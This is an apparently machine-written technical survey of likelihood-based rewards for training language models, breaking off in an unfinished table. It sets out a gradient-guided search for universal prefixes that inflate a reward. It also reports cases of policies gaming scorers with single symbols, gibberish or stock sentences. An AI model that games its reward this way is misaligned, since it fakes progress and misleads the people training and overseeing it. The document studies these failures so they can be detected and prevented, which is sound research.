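# Testing likelihood rewards for hackability: frozen scorers and rewards scored by the policy being trained

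## Likelihood rewards and the weights that compute them

A likelihood reward is a training signal for language models that measures how probable a known correct answer becomes after a model has written some reasoning about the question. Researchers use such rewards in reinforcement learning, where a model produces text, a reward function gives that text a number, and an optimiser changes the model's weights (the parameters that determine its behaviour) so that highly rewarded text becomes more frequent. In mathematics and programming, a simple rule can compare the model's final answer with the correct one and return 1 or 0. No such rule exists for a long proof or the next chapter of a novel, where a good answer can take many forms. Likelihood rewards are attractive for these tasks because they need only one example of a good answer.

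The policy is the language model being trained. Given a question, it writes reasoning text (such as a chain of thought, a plan or a forecast), usually followed by an answer. The reference answer comes from the data set and is either the known solution or the passage that came next in the book. The scorer is the set of weights that computes the probability of the reference answer given the reasoning text. It may be the policy or a different model.

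### Reading off the probability of an answer

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. To generate text, software draws a token from that distribution, appends it and repeats. In teacher forcing, one instead appends the reference answer to the question and the policy's reasoning text, then runs the scorer once over the whole sequence. This gives the probability of each token in the reference answer, given everything before it. Scoring this way takes little compute because it generates no text. *NOVER* (2025), which introduces one method of this family, reports that this scoring takes about 5% of training time.

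The way the reference answer is joined to the reasoning text can considerably change the probability of the answer's first token, so anyone testing a reward should copy this formatting exactly. In *Reinforcing General Reasoning Without Verifiers*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) end the reasoning text one character short of the full answer tag, because a tokenizer may split the characters at the boundary differently depending on what follows. Piao and Park (2026), in *GeneralThinker*, place the reference answer inside the box where the policy would have written its own. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Information Gain-based Policy Optimization*, precede it with a stock sentence saying that there is now enough information to answer.

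### Several rewards from the same probabilities

Write $p$ for the question, $z$ for the reasoning text, $a^*=(a_1,\dots,a_L)$ for the reference answer with its $L$ tokens, and $\pi$ for the scorer. The log-probability reward is

$$R_{\log}(z)=\log \pi(a^*\mid p,z)=\sum_{t=1}^{L}\log \pi(a_t\mid p,z,a_{<t}).$$

It equals zero when the scorer is certain of every token, and it falls as the answer becomes less probable. Long answers add up more terms than short ones, so many methods divide by the length and use the average per token:

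$$\ell(z)=\frac{1}{L}\,\log \pi(a^*\mid p,z).$$

The raw-probability reward drops the logarithm and uses $\pi(a^*\mid p,z)$ itself, the product of the token probabilities.

Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, compared these rewards on two sets of mathematics problems with checkable answers and two sets of material with long, uncheckable ones. Only the log-probability rewards did well on all four. The raw probability failed on long answers because multiplying many token probabilities together gives a number too small to learn from. A hundred tokens with a probability of 0.7 each give about 3 × 10⁻¹⁶, while their average log-probability is −0.36. Zhou and colleagues, whose method VeriFree uses the raw probability, kept only training questions with reference answers of fewer than seven tokens. Yu, Ji and colleagues (2025),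 in *RLPR*, average the token probabilities without taking logarithms, so that one improbable synonym does not make the whole score very low.

None of these numbers reveals by itself whether the reasoning text did anything. An easy answer scores well after any text at all. Likelihood lift corrects for this by subtracting the score that the same answer receives after a control $c$:

$$\text{lift}(z)=\ell(z)-\ell(c).$$

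The control can be an empty string, so that the reference answer directly follows the question, or a content-free prefix, which is a fixed string that carries no information about the question or its answer. Lift over the empty string includes any effect of simply having text between the question and the answer, which lift over a content-free prefix largely excludes. A lift figure therefore means little unless the reader knows which control was used.

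For example, a scorer might give the three tokens of a reference answer probabilities of 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9 without reasoning text, and 0.05, 0.7 and 0.9 with it. Yu and colleagues use these two triples to show how much one token can change a product of probabilities. Without reasoning text, the natural logarithms are −4.605, −0.357 and −0.105, which sum to −5.067 and average −1.689. With it, the first logarithm is −2.996, the sum is −3.458 and the average is −1.153. The lift is −1.153 + 1.689, or about 0.54 per token, and all of it comes from the first token.

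The same change looks quite different under the other formulas. The raw probability rises fivefold, from 0.0063 to 0.0315, while the mean token probability barely changes, from 0.537 to 0.550. Perplexity, the exponential of the negative average log-probability, falls as the answer becomes more predictable. Here it drops about 42%, from 5.41 to 3.17. A text that looks like a successful hack under one formula may look harmless under another, so a test has to use the formula that the training run will use.

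### How scores become updates

Most of these methods turn scores into updates through group-relative advantages, a device from the widely used algorithm GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization). The policy writes several samples for the same question, eight in the experiments of Zhou and colleagues. The advantage of sample $i$ is the distance of its reward $r_i$ from the group's mean $\mu$, usually divided by the group's standard deviation $\sigma$:

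$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mu}{\sigma}.$$

The optimiser then makes samples with a positive advantage more probable and samples with a negative one less so. Zhou and colleagues and Kwiatkowski and colleagues both compute the advantage by comparing each sample with the mean of the others, and skip the division.

Anything constant within a group cancels in this comparison, including the control, since $\ell(c)$ depends on the question and not on the sample. Rewarding lift therefore produces the same advantages as rewarding the plain average log-probability, provided no clipping or threshold is applied before the comparison. *NOVER* leaves the control out largely for this reason. The control matters in a test, because the tester wants to know whether a text helped at all and not only whether it scored higher than the others in its group.

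Because of this cancellation, training reinforces a useless phrase only while some samples in the group contain it and others do not. Once all eight open with the same phrase, comparing them neither reinforces nor discourages it. *CIGPO* (Dou, 2026) documents an extreme case of a vanished signal in a run that rewarded only the final answer. By step 150, every test output broke the required format. Every training sample came to receive the same penalty of −2.0, so all advantages were zero and the policy could not recover.

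### Whose weights do the scoring

Some methods freeze the scorer. *Learning to Reason for Long-Form Story Generation* (Gurung and Lapata, 2025) presents VR-CLI, in which the policy reads condensed information about a novel and plans the next chapter. The reward depends on the percentage by which the plan lowers the true chapter's perplexity under a copy of the policy frozen at the start of training. An improvement below 0.05% gets no reward, and one of 2% or more gets the full reward of 1. These thresholds are far below the 42% in the three-token example because a chapter can run to 5,000 words, and a plan leaves most of them about as hard to predict as before.

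Other frozen-scorer methods reward single steps of a longer interaction. *C-MIG* (Miao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) trains a model that searches medical documents before it makes a diagnosis, and rewards both the search and the model's summary of the results by how much each raises the likelihood of the correct diagnosis. Its scorer is a frozen base model, separate from the copy of the starting policy used to keep the trained policy from moving too far from it. Dou's CIGPO rewards each document the policy chooses to read by how much it raises the answer's log-probability under a frozen reference model. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) rewards a clarifying question by comparing the answer's log-probability with and without the user's reply, also under a frozen reference model. All three papers justify freezing the scorer in much the same way, arguing that the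 reward drifts if the scorer changes along with the policy.

*NOVER* raises the opposite objection, that a frozen scorer can diverge from the policy as the policy develops. Its scorer is a lagged copy of the policy. Every 100 steps, the copy's weights move a tenth of the way towards the policy's current weights, and they stay fixed in between.

In the remaining methods, the policy being trained scores its own reasoning. VeriFree uses the raw probability of the reference answer as the reward. When only one string is correct, this is the policy's chance of producing exactly that answer. JEPO (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*) uses the log-probability, or in a second version, the logarithm of the average probability over a group of samples. RLPR takes the mean token probability, subtracts the score without reasoning, and clips the result to between 0 and 1. IGPO (Wang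 and colleagues) trains search agents and rewards each turn by the rise in the answer's average log-probability since the previous turn. *A²TGPO* (Chen, Zong and colleagues, 2026) uses a probability version of this reward but compares each turn only with the same turn in other samples. GeneralThinker uses the log-probability of the boxed answer and adds a correction for individual reasoning tokens.

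| Method | Whose weights score | What they score | Does the gradient flow through the score? |
|---|---|---|---|
| VR-CLI, Gurung and Lapata | Frozen snapshot of the starting policy | Percentage fall in perplexity, in steps | No |
| C-MIG, Miao and colleagues | Frozen base model | Gain in average log-probability | No |
| CIGPO, Dou | Frozen reference model | Gain in log-probability per document | No |
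| CIGAsk, Li and colleagues | Frozen reference model | Gain in log-probability from a user's reply | No |
| *NOVER* | Lagged copy of the policy | Perplexity adjusted for reasoning length, as a rank within the group | No |
| RLPR, Yu and colleagues | Live policy | Gain in mean token probability, clipped | No |
| IGPO, Wang and colleagues | Live policy | Gain in average log-probability per turn | No |
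| A²TGPO, Chen and colleagues | Live policy | Gain in length-normalised probability per turn | No |
| GeneralThinker, Piao and Park | Live policy | Log-probability | No |
| VeriFree, Zhou and colleagues | Live policy | Raw probability | Yes, weighted by that probability |
| JEPO, Tang and colleagues | Live policy | Log-probability, or log of the group's average probability | Yes, with weight 1 in the single-sample version |

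The last column matters because a live score depends on the weights being trained. Most of the live methods treat the score as a constant when computing the gradient. Wang and colleagues, Chen and colleagues, and Piao and Park state this explicitly, and the gradient formula of Yu and colleagues implies it. VeriFree and JEPO also differentiate the score, which adds a supervised term that trains the weights directly to predict the reference answer. Even when the gradient through the score is blocked, each update still changes the scorer's weights before the next batch is scored.

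A method can also compute a likelihood with the policy being trained without using it as the main reward. *Information Gain-based Rollout Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses the current policy's answer likelihood chiefly to decide which branches of a search get more computation, while the reward for most completed branches depends on whether the final answer is correct. Hacking the likelihood in this method would mainly distort which samples the policy learns from.

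### What hacking means here

Hacking a reward means raising it without achieving what it is meant to measure. With likelihood rewards, a hack is reasoning text that makes the reference answer more probable under the scorer without helping anyone reach that answer.

Suppose the reference answer is a figure with its unit. A model asked directly tends to start explaining, so most of the probability at the first position goes to openers such as "To" or "First", and the correct figure gets 0.01. If the reasoning text is just the sentence "I have checked everything and will state only the final figure", probability moves from the openers to figures in general, both right and wrong, and the correct one rises to 0.05. If the probabilities of the other two tokens don't change, these are the probabilities of the worked example, and the lift over an empty string is again 0.54. But a person learns nothing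 about the answer from reading the sentence. The lift over another uninformative sentence of the same kind would probably be close to zero.

Designers of these rewards have had to deal with similar text. *Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks* (2025), which builds on VR-CLI, reports that the original reward produced very repetitive reasoning. To counter this, it subtracts from the reward the amount by which the same plan improves prediction of a randomly chosen chapter from a different book. This penalises general advice that would suit any chapter. Training with this term gave more varied plans.

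A policy can exploit rewards for successive steps in a different way, by first making the answer less probable and then collecting the reward for the recovery. The fall and the recovery would cancel if losses counted in full, but the retrieval reward used by Miao and colleagues sets losses to zero. As a precaution, they withhold the reward altogether unless the first search already helps. *Stepwise Intrinsic Rewards for Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) calls the pattern "pump-and-dump" and rewards a step only when it raises the answer's likelihood above every earlier level.

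A tester can search for such texts before training by holding a scorer fixed, trying many candidate prefixes on many questions, and recording the lift of each. Under VR-CLI, the scorer in that test is the same one that computes the reward throughout training. Under JEPO, a snapshot of the starting policy matches the live scorer only until the first update. After that, the weights change in response to the texts they have scored, and JEPO also trains them to predict the reference answers after those texts. This leaves open what, if anything, the tester can infer from a clean result on the snapshot about the reward a thousand steps later.

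## Stress-testing a frozen scorer

*Likelihood scoring for continuations of mathematical text* (Ranard, May 2026) gives a detailed example of such a test. Ranard had language models forecast the hidden endings of equations in research papers, then measured how much each forecast raised the probability of the true ending under a frozen scorer. The forecast corresponds to the reasoning text, and the true ending to the reference answer. Ranard trained no policy, but wanted to compare the forecasting models and to find out, before anyone uses the score as a reward, how far text that forecasts nothing can raise it.

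### Scoring the end of an equation

The data set contains 1,363 equation endings from 138 recent papers in quantum physics, high-energy theory and mathematical physics. A script cuts each displayed equation at a relation or operator in its middle third and hides the remaining 50 to 400 characters. The forecasting model reads the preceding 10,000 characters of the paper and the visible start of the equation, then continues from the cut. Ranard used OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 nano and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 as forecasters, each at several levels of reasoning effort. The scorers were Qwen3-8B, with about 8 billion parameters, and Kimi K2.6, with about a trillion. They come from unrelated companies, so a result that holds under both is less likely to be specific to one model family.

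The scorer's input is a scaffold, a fixed template with a slot for the policy's forecast, and doesn't include the 10,000 characters. The template shows the visible start of the equation, completed with the forecast, under the comment "First equation". It then repeats the visible start under "Same equation", and the scorer assigns probabilities to the tokens of the true ending. A language model tends to copy a complete equation when the same opening appears again, so a correct forecast makes the true ending nearly certain. In a toy case where the true ending is X + A + B, a perfect forecast gives an average log-probability of −0.008 under Qwen3-8B, compared with −3.305 when the slot is empty.

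Ranard's headline score differs from the plain average log-probability in one respect. It puts a floor of −2 under each token:

$$\text{clipLL}_2=\frac{1}{L}\sum_{t=1}^{L}\max\bigl(\log \pi(a_t\mid p,z,a_{<t}),\,-2\bigr).$$

With the floor at a log-probability of −2, every token with a probability below about 0.135 counts the same. The floor limits a side effect of good forecasts. When a forecast matches the true equation for several tokens, the scorer gives the forecast's next token a high probability. If the paper then departs from the forecast, perhaps only by writing the same terms in another order, that one token lowers the score far more than it would have without the forecast, and it can outweigh everything the forecast got right. In the toy case, the forecast X + B + A is mathematically equivalent to the true ending, but it scores −0.713 without the floor and −0.407 with it. Yu and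 colleagues average probabilities for much the same reason.

The floor also determines which hacks the test can detect. The uninformative sentence in the earlier example raised the correct figure's probability from 0.01 to 0.05. Both values are below 0.135, so the sentence's clipped lift is zero instead of 0.54. Other texts score better with the floor than without it. Under Qwen3-8B, forecasts by GPT-5.4 nano at high effort beat a control made of nearby paper text by 0.108 per token on the clipped score but lose to it by 0.048 on the unclipped score, because the forecasts make a few tokens much less probable. A policy trained on the clipped score could therefore be rewarded for text that helps with most tokens but is badly wrong about a few.

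### The controls, from weakest to strongest

A forecast may score well partly because the text in the slot looks like physics. Ranard therefore compared GPT-5.5's high-effort forecasts with controls that contain no forecast, using Qwen3-8B as the scorer. All figures are clipped lift per token over the empty scaffold.

| What the scorer receives | Lift | Standard error | Endings | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
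| Empty scaffold | 0 | – | 731 | 74 |
| Recent context, same budget | 0.096 | 0.006 | 731 | 74 |
| Recent context, triple budget | 0.164 | 0.007 | 731 | 74 |
| Context only, with a scorer fine-tuned on context | 0.200 | 0.017 | 220 | 25 |
| GPT-5.5 forecast | 0.298 | 0.010 | 731 | 74 |
| True ending | 0.569 | 0.013 | 731 | 74 |

The same-budget control gives the scorer the paper's own text from just before the equation, with as many characters as the hidden ending plus 40. It represents a policy that just fills its slot with nearby source text. Tripling the amount of text adds another 0.068. Neither control uses the scaffold, so the scorer receives only the context followed by the start of the equation. When Ranard put the same context into the scaffold's slot in a pilot, it gave no gain over leaving the slot empty. A policy rewarded through this scaffold could therefore probably not get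 the 0.096 gain by pasting, which makes the control a stricter standard than the attack it represents.

For the fine-tuned control, Ranard trained a LoRA adapter (a small set of extra weights added to a model) so that Qwen3-8B would predict equation endings from context alone, using an objective based on the clipped score. He then evaluated it on 220 endings from papers absent from that training. The GPT-5.5 forecasts, scored by the original Qwen3-8B, beat this control by 0.082 per token, with a standard error of 0.013. The table suggests a larger margin of 0.098, the difference between lifts of 0.298 and 0.200, but the 0.298 comes from the larger set of 731 endings. On the 220 shared endings, the forecasts' lift must be about 0.28. A scorer with some extra training and no forecast therefore reaches roughly seven-tenths of the forecasts' lift, so lift over an empty scaffold greatly overstates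 how much of a score is due to forecasting.

GPT-5.4 nano's forecasts beat same-budget context under both scorers but did not beat the fine-tuned control. This matters for training because a policy often starts out weak. If some string could raise the scorer's likelihoods as much as fine-tuning did, a policy at nano's level would gain at least as much reward from finding that string as from the forecasts it can already write.

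The last row comes from putting the true ending in the slot. Ranard treats it as a reference point because some peculiar string might in principle score higher. He argues that text with no information about the particular equation should not come close to this level across many endings, and that an attack would have to compete with forecasts that are often nearly perfect. At high effort, GPT-5.5's forecasts score −0.10 or better on 16.3% of the endings, and the maximum score is zero.

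That argument limits how large a hack can be, but reinforcement learning can amplify small ones. Because advantages are relative to the group, a phrase that slightly raises the reward of every sample containing it will spread. The benchmark's results suggest that a very small increase is enough. GPT-5.5's lift over same-budget context under Qwen3-8B is 0.166 with no reasoning and 0.201 with high effort, a gain of 0.035 for an average of almost 4,800 hidden reasoning tokens per forecast. Under Kimi K2.6 the gain is 0.038. A fixed phrase worth 0.04 would raise the reward at least as much as all that reasoning.

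### Why a fine-tuned scorer is the nearest static stand-in

Only the fine-tuned control changes the scorer's weights. Like a live scorer during training, it has become better at predicting this kind of answer, whatever text it is given. It also shows roughly how much that improvement alone can move scores. Context earned 0.200 under the fine-tuned weights. Under the original weights, and with a different selection of endings, it earned 0.096 or 0.164, depending on the amount of context. Those shifts are about as large as the differences between strong and weak forecasters.

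Ranard uses this control because gradient descent on many weights is generally a more flexible way to prime the scorer than putting a clever string in its input. The control should therefore capture most of what a policy could gain by filling its slot with context, rearranging that context, or steering the scorer into the right format.

Some theory supports the comparison. *Learning without training* (2025) proves that, for a single transformer block, adding a context gives the same output as leaving it out and making a rank-1 change, the simplest kind of matrix change, to the block's feedforward weights. *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (2025) extends the proof to the architecture of Google's Gemma models. Weights can also do things that prompts cannot. *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (2023) constructs small data sets that a transformer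 can fit by adjusting its weights but not with any prompt, however long. However, the equivalent weight change in the first result is different for each token and context, whereas a LoRA adapter is one fixed change for every input. A single string can therefore affect different questions in different ways, and nothing guarantees that ordinary fine-tuning would find an adapter that does the same.

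A fixed prefix can sometimes improve a frozen scorer as much as retraining it would. In *Prompt Tuning GPT-2 language model for parameter-efficient domain adaptation of ASR systems*, Dingliwal, Shenoy and colleagues (2021) used a frozen GPT-2 to rank candidate transcripts of customer calls. For each type of business, they learned a prefix of 50 vectors by minimising the loss on 1,000 sample sentences, then put it before every sentence. With the larger of two GPT-2 models, this reduced transcription errors slightly more than retraining all 345 million weights did (8.1% against 7.1% for airlines, and 13.1% against 11.2% for fast food). With 50,000 sentences, full retraining did better in two of the four domains, by as much as 16.2% against 11.1%. A prefix of one vector, or of frequent words picked by hand, did little. The learned prefixes were free vectors, whereas a policy can write only real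 tokens, so the result is closer to a high ceiling on priming than to an actual hack.

Ranard's control differs from a live scorer in two ways. First, Ranard's adapter was trained once, on text that Ranard chose, and then stayed fixed. A live scorer keeps learning from what the policy has just written, so a habit in the policy's text can shape the weights that later reward it. Second, Ranard compares a forecast under the original weights with context under the fine-tuned weights. In self-scored training, the same current weights score every sample in a group, so only a change that favours some texts over others would distort the advantages. The control was not designed to detect such a change.

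### Two routes the controls leave open

Ranard names two strategies that none of these controls test. In the first, a policy writes a real forecast and adds a phrase that primes the scorer. The controls contain no forecast, so they don't measure how much such a phrase would add to one. Part of GPT-5.5's lift could therefore come from priming, even though it beat the fine-tuned control. In the second, the policy writes odd strings that exploit the scorer in ways no natural fine-tuning would imitate. Ranard writes that testing the remaining possibilities would require optimising the policy's text directly against a frozen scorer that understands the scaffold, and lists stronger adversarial searches among the natural next steps.

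A toy example in the same paper suggests that the search would be worthwhile. Ranard replaced the scaffold with the single sentence "Here are some equations involving some sums." This raised the clipped score of X + A + B by 0.440 over the empty scaffold, and the unclipped score by about 1.36. Although the sentence reveals that a sum is coming, and this is only one artificial equation, the gain required no optimisation.

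### Searching for one prefix that works on many questions

The missing experiment looks for a single string $s$ that raises the reward on many unrelated questions at once. Let $r_i(s)$ be the reward for question $i$ when the policy's slot contains only $s$. The search maximises the average over $N$ pairs of questions and reference answers:

$$\max_{s}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} r_i(s).$$

The string must be optimised over many pairs, because a string optimised for one pair can encode that pair's answer. *Evil twins are not that evil* (2024) does this on purpose, optimising a separate prompt for each target continuation so that the model will produce it. A string shared by hundreds of questions is too short to encode all their answers.

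The standard method goes back to Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, who searched for short strings that make a classifier err on any input. Their best-known example, "zoning tapping fiennes", cut a sentiment classifier's accuracy on positive film reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%. Trying every token at every position is too expensive, so the method uses the gradient to guess which swaps will help. Inside the model, each token corresponds to a vector called its embedding. If $e_w$ is the embedding of a candidate token $w$, $e_{s_j}$ that of the token now at position $j$, and $g_j$ the gradient of the average reward with respect to the latter, then swapping in $w$ changes the reward by approximately

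$$(e_w-e_{s_j})^{\top} g_j .$$

For a likelihood reward, the whole procedure would run as follows.

1. Divide the question-answer pairs into a search set and a held-out set. Split by source document, so that two equations from one paper never fall on opposite sides.
2. Choose a length and fill the slot with neutral tokens, such as the word "the" repeated.
3. At each position, rank all possible swaps with the formula above. Compute the exact reward for the most promising ones on a batch of pairs, keep the best, and move on to the next position. Repeat until the reward stops rising.
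4. Restart from several different strings and choose the winner using the search set only.
5. Score the winner on the held-out pairs, together with the empty slot, random strings of the same length, plain filler of the same length, and ordinary context of the same length.

Ranard's floor complicates step 3. A token below −2 contributes no gradient, so the search can't use the gradient to find swaps that would eventually lift that token above the floor. Ranard added a small unclipped term to the objective for this reason in a related fine-tuning experiment. A prefix search can include such a term when it proposes swaps, as long as it accepts or rejects them by the exact reward.

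To test for priming added to real forecasts, one can instead put the string $s$ before the policy's own text $z_i$ and maximise $r_i(s+z_i)-r_i(z_i)$. In Ranard's scaffold, the string could go in a LaTeX comment, which would not change the typeset equation. This version probably matters more for training, since the reward gives a policy that already forecasts well no incentive to stop forecasting.

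### What the comparison strings are for

The lift over an empty slot is the reward a policy could gain. The other comparisons show where that lift comes from, and recent results on language models suggest that several of them are necessary.

Adding length alone can improve a model's answers. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) placed dots, counting sequences or the alphabet between a question and its answer. On questions that require recalling a number and adding another to it, DeepSeek V3's accuracy rose from 54% to about 72%. The model used the extra positions to carry out intermediate steps, and the researchers could read many of the intermediate values from its internal states. Accuracy was about 10 points lower with scrambled filler, and filler placed before the question did not help. Random strings are therefore too weak a control on their own, because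 their disorder may hurt the scorer in a way that rows of dots would not. All the strings also have to occupy the same position in the prompt.

Sometimes almost any added text will shift a frozen scorer towards an answer. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) measured how far one-word system prompts shift a frozen model towards one of two paired answers. On OLMo, every word tested gave a similar shift, including "thing". On Qwen, a specially trained token added 0.6 to 1.6 to the difference in log-probability between the answers, and on Gemma it added nothing. A tester who tried one clever word on OLMo, without a random word for comparison, would have credited that word with an effect that comes from having a word in that position.

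A fair random baseline also has to account for selection. If the search tried 50,000 candidates, the winner should beat whichever of a large batch of random strings scores best on the same search set, not just the average random string.

Another control that helps to interpret a hit is to score each question with another question's reference answer. If a prefix raises the likelihood of mismatched answers as much as that of correct ones, its effect is pure priming. In two examples from Dingliwal and colleagues, the learned prefix for insurance calls reduced the perplexity of the correct "i would like to retrieve my quote" from 238.1 to 21.4, and that of the mistaken "i would like to retrieve my code" from 172.5 to 40.4. These are lifts of about 2.4 and 1.5 in log-probability per token, so most of the effect was a general increase in the likelihood of insurance-related language. The method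 mentioned earlier that subtracts how much a plan benefits a chapter of a different book builds the same comparison into the reward.

### Published searches on related scorers

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have run this search on a scorer of reference-answer likelihood. The parts of the search already exist separately, and some are years old.

*AutoPrompt* (2020) comes closest in its objective. It searches for one set of prompt tokens that raises the likelihood of the correct label over batches of examples, using the gradient to propose swaps and exact scores to choose among them. Its purpose was to draw out what a model already knows, so a higher likelihood counted as success. *Factual Probing Is [MASK]* (2021) showed that this reading is risky because optimised prompts can exploit regularities in the training answers, such as some answers being common. To estimate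 how much they do so, it also optimised prompts for a network with random weights, which contains no facts to recall. A prefix that merely favours common answers is the kind of hack that a reward test is meant to find. Splitting the data by document will not remove this hack, and should not, because the training run would reward it too.

Some text-quality metrics have a related weakness. *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (2022) reports that repeating frequent phrases can fool metrics based on log-probability. Those metrics score the generated text itself, so predictable text scores well. A likelihood reward scores the tokens of the reference answer, which the policy cannot replace, so this direct form of the attack does not work.

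Other searches target models that output a verdict or a grade. *Is LLM-as-a-Judge Robust?* (2024) used greedy search to find a phrase that raises the scores a model gives to summaries and dialogue responses. It searched on 20% of the passages, tested the phrase on the other 80%, then tried it on three other models. *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) ran the nearest recent equivalent of the procedure above. It targeted process reward models, which grade the individual steps of a solution. It optimised strings of 1, 50 or 100 tokens on eight flawed solutions to problems from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, and tested them on eight from 2025. For the 1.5-billion-parameter Skywork model, 100 tokens raised the average held-out reward from 0.305 to 0.924. Many of those tokens were connectives such as "Therefore" and "Thus".

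A likelihood scorer is probably harder to attack than these graders, because its target changes with every question, whereas a grader has a single output that the same attack can raise on every input. Wallace and colleagues likewise noted, when they attacked text generation, that no trigger can force one specific continuation on every input, so they aimed at a set of texts with similar content. A universal prefix can raise the likelihood only of what the reference answers have in common, such as their format, notation, style and most frequent values. Such lifts would probably be modest, but the difference between high effort and no reasoning in Ranard's data is also only 0.035.

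### Reading a null result

If the best prefix does no better than random strings on the held-out pairs, how much that result rules out depends on four choices the tester made and on whether the test could have detected a small lift. Ranard's paired comparisons between reasoning levels have standard errors of about 0.003 on 1,363 endings. The eight held-out solutions in *Reward Under Attack* were enough to reveal a jump of 0.6 but would be far too few to detect a lift of 0.03.

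**Prefix length.** A search can be exhaustive at a length of one token. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) scored every possible single-token response on ten reward models, and noted that longer searches quickly become intractable. Longer strings are also more effective. On the small Skywork model, the gain on held-out problems was 0.030 with one token, 0.224 with 50 and 0.619 with 100. A policy in training may write thousands of tokens, so failing to find an exploit at length 20 is only weak evidence that the policy couldn't find one.

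A search can fail because the scorer is robust or because the optimiser is weak. Tiwari and colleagues conclude that a third model, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, resists optimisation entirely, but their numbers are also consistent with a weak optimiser. On the solutions used for the search, the reward was 0.658 with no added tokens and at best 0.437 with them. On the 7-billion-parameter Skywork model, 100 tokens did slightly worse than 50, even though a longer string gives the optimiser more options. Before trusting a null result, a tester should check that the same search works on a case it must be able to solve, such as a single pair where the added tokens may encode the answer.

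**Scaffold.** Ranard's equation template strongly encourages copying, so a meaningless string in its slot may make the same string more probable as the continuation and the true ending less probable. A null result with this template would not carry over to a looser format. For longer passages of prose and equations, Ranard used a scaffold that presents the forecast as notes on what comes next. With it, GPT-5.5's lift over recent context was only 0.035 over the first 50 tokens of the true text and 0.011 over the first 400, and Ranard found this scaffold easier to beat with a scorer trained on context. In that setting, even a very weak prefix could compete with the forecast. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026), which audits language models acting as judges, avoids a mismatch between testing and training by scoring its test strings under exactly the configuration used later in training.

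The scaffold also limits what the attacker can change. Tiwari and colleagues inserted tokens between the question and a flawed solution, and left the solution in place. When they trained a policy against the same Qwen scorer, the policy dropped the solution and wrote only a stock opening sentence, which earned full reward. The token search could not have found this output. A prefix search should therefore include runs in which the string replaces the reasoning text entirely.

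Results for one scorer may not hold for a closely related one. The 100-token attack that added 0.619 on the small Skywork model added 0.058 on the larger one. Ranard ran the full series of controls only under Qwen3-8B, so even the comparison with the fine-tuned scorer has no equivalent for Kimi K2.6. A null result applies only to the weights tested, so for a self-scored run the tester would have to repeat the search on later checkpoints.

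## Whether a tested frozen scorer holds up in training

A scorer can pass a prefix search and still fail in training for two reasons. The policy may search harder than the tester did and find text that the tester never tried. Or the scorer's weights may change, so that text that didn't raise the reward during the test raises it later. Only the first can happen with a frozen scorer, because the same text always gets the same score. Both can happen in a self-scored run, and they look alike because in each case the reward rises while the answers fail to improve. Runs against frozen scorers show how much damage harder searching does by itself. Without that comparison, a tester may attribute a failure to the scorer's changing weights when a frozen scorer would have failed too.

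In an experiment outside language models, *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) trained agents on a learned reward model that stayed frozen after pretraining. Freezing was enough to prevent reward hacking where the model already captured the true reward. In the Absent Supervisor test environment, the model did not capture the true reward, and the agent hacked the reward even though the model never changed. The paper says the model was frozen because a model that kept updating would have learned to predict the bonus that the hack earned.

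### What training finds that a test misses

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on mathematics problems with a two-stage reward. A rule first compared the policy's answer with the correct one. If the rule rejected the answer, a verifier (here a language model that judges whether two answers agree) checked it again, in case it was correct but in an unusual format. Fine-tuning one such verifier, with 1.5 billion parameters, improved its performance on a fixed set of responses. Among answers the rule had rejected, the verifier recognised 62% of the correct ones, up from 49%, and 73% of those it accepted were correct, up from 68%.

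During training, GPT-4o independently graded the responses to 1,000 training questions at each checkpoint. Its grades matched the training reward for about 450 iterations. Then the reward rose sharply while GPT-4o's grades fell steeply. The policy had learned to output a single character such as "{", or a long run of meaningless text, which the verifier accepted. The reward and GPT-4o's grades also diverged on two other data sets, after about 400 and 200 iterations.

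The test before training measured accuracy on ordinary responses, without trying to fool the verifier. From a set of 8,000 examples, it used only one model's responses that the rule had not accepted. During training, the policy wrote 8,192 responses per iteration, or about 3.7 million by iteration 450. Even a small attack would have exposed the weakness. When Huang and colleagues later tried 13 kinds of meaningless or manipulative answers on 471 problems, bare symbols fooled this verifier 29.5% of the time. So the failure is strong evidence against relying on accuracy tests, but much weaker evidence against a proper prefix search.

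In Tiwari and colleagues' work, training also exploited a Qwen grader that resisted a proper search, the token attack. Across their training runs, rewards passed 0.9 while accuracy stayed below 4%. A much cruder test had already shown a weakness in the grader. When Tiwari and colleagues paired solutions with unrelated questions, its rewards mostly stayed high, so they depended little on whether the text addressed the question.

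A scorer can also fail the tests without being hacked in training. Huang and colleagues made their verifier from a 1.5-billion-parameter model that accepted bare symbols 23.6% of the time and gibberish 20.8% of the time, yet they saw no hacking when they trained a policy against that model. They suspect that the policy was too weak to exploit these flaws. If so, a scorer that holds up against a small policy may still be hacked by a larger one.

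### A frozen model's likelihood as the reward

Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, tested a reward closer to the ones in question. Their policy, the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3, answers requests that come with checkable constraints, such as including exactly five numbers. The main reward is the share of constraints that a program finds satisfied. To this they added a bonus for the likelihood of the response under a frozen copy of the starting policy, which saw the request without its constraints:

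$$r=r_{\text{check}}+0.1\,\exp\bigl(\ell(y)\bigr)\quad\text{if } r_{\text{check}}>0,$$

where $\ell(y)$ is the average log-probability per token of the response $y$. GPT-5.6 Sol rated the quality of the responses from 1 to 10.

| Training reward | Average log-likelihood | Rated quality | Response length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
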